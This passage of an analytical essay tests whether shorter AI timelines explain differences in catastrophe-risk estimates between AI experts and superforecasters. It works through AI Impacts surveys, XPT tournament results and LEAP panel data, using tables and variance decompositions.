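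The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. That could mean timelines matter more to people who know AI well. McCaslin and colleagues could not test this, because all their experts were highly concerned about AI and their superforecasters were relatively sceptical.

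## Repeated surveys, 2016 to 2026: what happened to risk as timelines shortened

Between 2022 and 2026, AI researchers and superforecasters both came to expect advanced AI much sooner. If timelines drive estimates of risk, those estimates should have risen too, but AI researchers' estimates did not, at least up to 2023. The superforecasters' timelines have caught up with the experts', so any remaining gap between the two groups' risk estimates must now come mostly from something other than timelines.

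### AI researchers from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts put many of the same questions to machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report how the answers changed:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
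| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Researchers wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell by five percentage points, and the median did not change.

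This tests only part of the timelines explanation. The question set no deadline and assumed that HLMI will exist, so expecting HLMI sooner could raise risk estimates only because there would be less time to make it safe.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the time researchers expected before HLMI shrank from 37 years to 24. In McAleese's model, where each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one point, losing 13 years would add 13 points. Even at a fifth of that rate, the mean risk estimate should have risen by 2.6 points, but it fell. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, because 559 people answered in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points, chance would typically separate the two means by less than one point.

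On average, the researchers gave slightly less probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so they had not simply become more optimistic. The constant median is also less informative than it looks, because so many people answer exactly 5%.

Other changes could have lowered the estimates and hidden an effect of timelines. In the months between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, many researchers signed two widely publicised letters about AI safety, and governments began to discuss regulation. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates because of this kind of response. If many researchers reasoned the same way, better prospects for regulation could have outweighed the lost time. Each survey also drew a fresh sample, so nobody can check whether the people whose timelines shortened most became more worried. The 2023 survey covered six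 publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new venues.

It is also unclear how much researchers' views of AI changed. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. Views of what would follow HLMI hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI.

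Between 2016 and 2022 the date for HLMI moved by only one year, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, and the share of researchers who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose by 19 points. When the date then moved by 13 years, that share rose by only two points. Researchers' concern about AI can evidently grow for reasons unrelated to the date they give for HLMI. The contrast is imperfect because an unchanged date would still have been six years closer by 2022.

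If a question did not assume that HLMI will arrive, the answers would also reflect doubts about its arrival. AI Impacts asked two such questions in both years, but only 149 and 162 people answered them in 2022, too few to measure a change of a few points. AI Impacts' 2024 survey may help. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon".

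### How the 2022 AI forecasts turned out

Participants in the 2022 tournament have had more reason than most to shorten their timelines, because AI progress was soon faster than many of them had forecast. They underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuaLITY (reading comprehension of long passages). Superforecasters underestimated it by more than experts did. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that some of the tournament's forecasts for the price of computing power and the cost of training large models also proved inaccurate early on.

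*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups did much better than educated members of the public across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so these errors were not part of a general failure at forecasting. Participants did not underestimate every technology either; they expected climate technology to improve faster than it did.

Forecasters made the same kind of mistake in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems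 out of 15, and that other models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it sounds.

If shorter timelines lead people to expect more risk, each of these surprises should have raised forecasters' estimates of catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimates should have risen more, since their timelines needed more revision.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best place to look for such a change. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since the summer of 2025, surveying AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Many of the same people answer each time, so researchers can track how individuals change their minds, which they can't do with the AI Impacts surveys.

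LEAP began with 339 experts, a broader group than the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, most of whom had worked or published on risk. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the people who completed LEAP's first three surveys included 68 economists, mostly professors, and 76 people from the AI industry. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. So LEAP includes some staff of frontier laboratories, but most of its experts work elsewhere.

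The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences in expectations between occupations in the first three surveys, and few between these experts and the superforecasters. Where the two groups differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

By spring 2026, even that difference had disappeared on some of the most important questions. In the April and May survey, both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone by 2028, and experts by 2030: an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

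Comparisons with 2022 need care because the tournament's AGI question depended on Nick Bostrom's verdict and only five AI specialists answered it. Superforecasters' estimates appear to have risen substantially, while experts' estimates changed little. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. Superforecasters' 2026 answers imply a 40% chance by 2047 (80% × 50%). The experts' figure for 2050 was 46% in the tournament and is 40% on the panel, a small fall that probably reflects the different mix of people.

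Superforecasters also now expect AI to affect society more than they did in mid-2025. LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists gave probabilities for the level AI would reach by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them halved.

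In 2026, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, while the superforecasters gave them 23% and 8.5%. The groups now seem to expect AI of roughly the same importance at roughly the same time. This weakens McCluskey's explanation of the dispute, that people expected AI of very different power.

But in the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Because the two groups' timelines are so similar, this 12-point difference must come mainly from what people think AI will do. It is only weak evidence about catastrophe, since a person can expect a good outcome and still see a 5% chance of disaster. Some of the experts' pessimism was also about relationships, with 68.4% of them thinking AI would make people worse at forming meaningful ones, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

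### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

A few weeks later, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability of an AI catastrophe, once assuming that AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and once assuming that it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for experts:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
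|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The table hints that the experts think slow progress would reduce the danger as well as postpone it, although the rapid scenario also brings more capable AI. If slow progress only postponed the danger, the ratio should keep shrinking at later deadlines, because the slow world would have time to catch up. For example, if AGI arrived in 2030 in the rapid world and in 2055 in the slow one, and added a small, steady risk each year from then on, the rapid world would have had 70 years of exposure by 2100 and the slow one 45, a ratio of only about 1.6. In the table, the ratio falls between 2030 and 2050 but then stays at 5.

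The experts seem to believe that rapid progress makes AI more dangerous, not just dangerous sooner. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

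The assumption about AI progress also seems to have affected only the experts' estimates of AI risk, not their estimates of other risks. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. These sums are rough because they combine medians of separate answers, but they fit the idea that people adjust their estimates of AI risk when they change their assumptions about AI progress.

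Among experts, then, the link from timelines to risk looks strong. The superforecasters' answers to the same question would show how much of the 2026 gap between the groups remains when both assume the same progress, but the Institute's report on this survey doesn't include them. The report also doesn't break down the experts' answers by occupation, so readers can't compare laboratory staff with economists.

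In 2022, the AI specialists' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. If that ratio still holds within each scenario, the superforecasters' medians will be near 0.4% for slow progress and 1.8% for rapid progress, and the convergence in timelines will have done almost nothing to narrow the gap in risk estimates. If the superforecasters' medians are instead close to the specialists' 2% and 10%, that gap has disappeared along with the difference in timelines.

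A new overall estimate from the superforecasters would also be useful. Their 2022 estimate was 2.13%, and their AGI forecasts then implied a median date of about 2066, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. That date is now 2047. If each year after AGI adds the same small risk, the earlier date and the slightly higher chance of arrival should have raised their estimate to about 3.5%. Less time to prepare could have raised it further. In McAleese's model, the risk is 6% if superintelligence arrives in 2066 and 25% if it arrives in 2047. The same proportional rise would take the superforecasters' much lower estimate to about 9%. An estimate still near 2% would count against both versions of the timelines explanation, unless good news about regulation or safety research had cancelled the effect.

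A smaller gap between experts and superforecasters could be misleading, however, because LEAP's experts seem less worried than the tournament's AI specialists were. In February 2026 the median LEAP expert gave slow progress about a 24% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. The Institute has not reported the risk of catastrophe under moderate progress, but it presumably lies between the risks under slow and rapid progress. Weighting the scenarios by these odds gives an overall risk between 3.7% and 8%, compared with the specialists' 12% in 2022. The two groups gave similar dates for AGI, so timelines probably explain little of the difference. The gap could therefore shrink simply because the expert group now includes more economists and fewer people who study catastrophes.

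In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. So superforecasters do not expect AI to be harmless. If their estimates of catastrophe do turn out to be lower than the experts', the two groups must disagree about whether AI could go further and kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith in a similar way, roughly accepting his odds of a trillion-dollar failure but not his odds of permanent disempowerment.

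### Splitting disagreement into odds and effects

The comparison missing for catastrophe has been made for economic growth. Karger and colleagues studied whether forecasters disagree about AI's effect on the US economy because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what a given level of AI would do. They cite the economist Tom Cunningham as the clearest advocate of the first explanation.

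Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave the probability of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant, able to do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
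- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days.

They then forecast growth and employment overall and within each scenario. This separates two kinds of belief that most surveys mix together.

The first LEAP survey had shown how easy it is to misinterpret the probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, objected that panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A forecaster who is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case and that a quarter of panelists will call it rapid should answer 25%. So should one who sees a 25% chance that everybody will call it rapid and otherwise expects nobody to. They give the same answer even though only the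 second is uncertain about the pace of AI.

The study measures the sources of disagreement using a hypothetical random draw. A forecaster is picked at random, then a scenario according to that forecaster's odds, then a growth rate according to their forecast for that scenario. The variance of the resulting growth rate is the sum of four parts. Two measure each forecaster's own uncertainty, about which scenario will happen and about growth within it. The other two measure disagreement between forecasters, about the odds of the scenarios and about growth within them.

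The study illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it does not. Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress makes up 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about growth in each case makes up 3.1%, so the odds account for nearly four fifths of the disagreement between the two.

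The real forecasters were very different. The figures below are shares of the total variance in forecasts for 2050, and the remainder is almost entirely each forecaster's own uncertainty:

| Forecast for 2050 | Group | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Economists and AI experts | 26.3% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth | Superforecasters | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | Economists and AI experts | 51.5% | 0.4% |
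| Share of adults in the labour force | Superforecasters | 25.4% | 0.2% |

Differences in the odds people give to rapid progress therefore explain only about 1% or 2% of their disagreement. The share is a little higher for 2030 forecasts, but still below 5% for growth.

These percentages probably understate the importance of timelines, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one category. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both fall into that category, and they would forecast very different economies in 2050. The method counts their disagreement as one about effects, although it is about dates. Among the economists and AI experts, about three quarters of the disagreement over growth in 2050 arises within the combined category.

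The remaining quarter does not have this problem, because it arises among people who are all assuming that AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030. A quarter is a large share for a scenario that the median expert gave only a 10% chance. People disagree more about the economy when they assume very capable AI.

### Growth forecasts by occupation

LEAP panelists answered a shorter version of this survey in February 2026. Karger and colleagues report their medians by occupation, which makes it possible to compare technical people with superforecasters under the same assumption about AI:

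| Group | People | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Growth in 2050 after slow progress | Growth in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy specialists | 126 | 23% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | 51 | 15% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Economists | 54 | 20% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| All experts | 231 | 20% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 15% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Computer scientists and superforecasters both gave rapid progress a 15% chance, and they expected nearly the same growth if progress was slow. But if progress was rapid, the computer scientists expected 5.5% growth and the superforecasters 3.4%. The computer scientists also expected more growth from rapid progress than the economists did, though they thought it less likely. In this survey, technical engagement goes with expecting larger effects from powerful AI, but not with expecting it sooner. However,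 the two groups' growth forecasts overlap a great deal. Assuming rapid progress, the middle half of computer scientists gave answers from 3.8% to 10%, and the middle half of superforecasters from 2.5% to 5.1%.

We can use these medians to roughly repeat the swap between Ana and Carl. Weighting each group's growth forecasts by its odds for the three scenarios gives an average of about 3.6% for all experts and 2.8% for superforecasters. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' odds but kept their own views of the effects, their average would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, or 5% of the gap. If the experts adopted the superforecasters' odds, their average would fall by 0.1 percentage points, or 14% of the gap. The exact shares are not reliable, because both averages are higher than the groups' direct forecasts of 3.0% and 2.5%, but no plausible correction would make the odds the main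 source of disagreement.

### The same split for catastrophe

Differences in the odds people give to rapid progress might affect their estimates of catastrophe more than their forecasts of growth. When experts assume rapid progress, their forecast for growth in 2050 doubles, from 2.5% to 5%, but their estimate of catastrophe increases fivefold.

Differences in timelines still explain little of the gap between experts and superforecasters. Suppose superforecasters shared the median expert's views of the danger in each scenario and differed only in how likely they thought each scenario was. With the February odds, the experts' overall risk estimate would be 1.02 to 1.14 times the superforecasters', depending on how dangerous moderate progress is. That would explain 1% to 7% of a log gap as large as the one in 2022. Even if one person were certain of slow progress and another of rapid progress,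 the median expert's risks for those scenarios would make their estimates differ by a factor of only 5, less than the factor of 5.6 between the two groups in the tournament.

Like the study of growth, this calculation is limited because it covers only differences in what people expect by 2030. Accounting for disagreement about later decades would require separate estimates of the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives in, say, the 2030s, the 2050s and the 2080s. That disagreement can hardly explain a gap between the two groups, because their median dates are now so close. It could still explain much of the disagreement between individuals, since the median expert alone puts a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

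The method also needs a small change to apply to catastrophe, which either happens or does not, whereas growth can take many values. For an event with a probability of 5%, nearly all of the variance would come from each forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, which does not explain why forecasters disagree. An analyst should split only the variation between people's estimates, preferably on a log scale so that a few very high answers do not dominate.

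LEAP already has most of the data needed to test whether the people who expect AGI soonest also give the highest estimates of catastrophe when everyone assumes the same progress to 2030. Its panelists gave their dates for AGI in April and May 2026, and their estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress a few weeks later. An analyst could match the two sets of answers and run the test separately for laboratory staff, academics and superforecasters. The Institute planned to devote its next survey to the benefits of AI.
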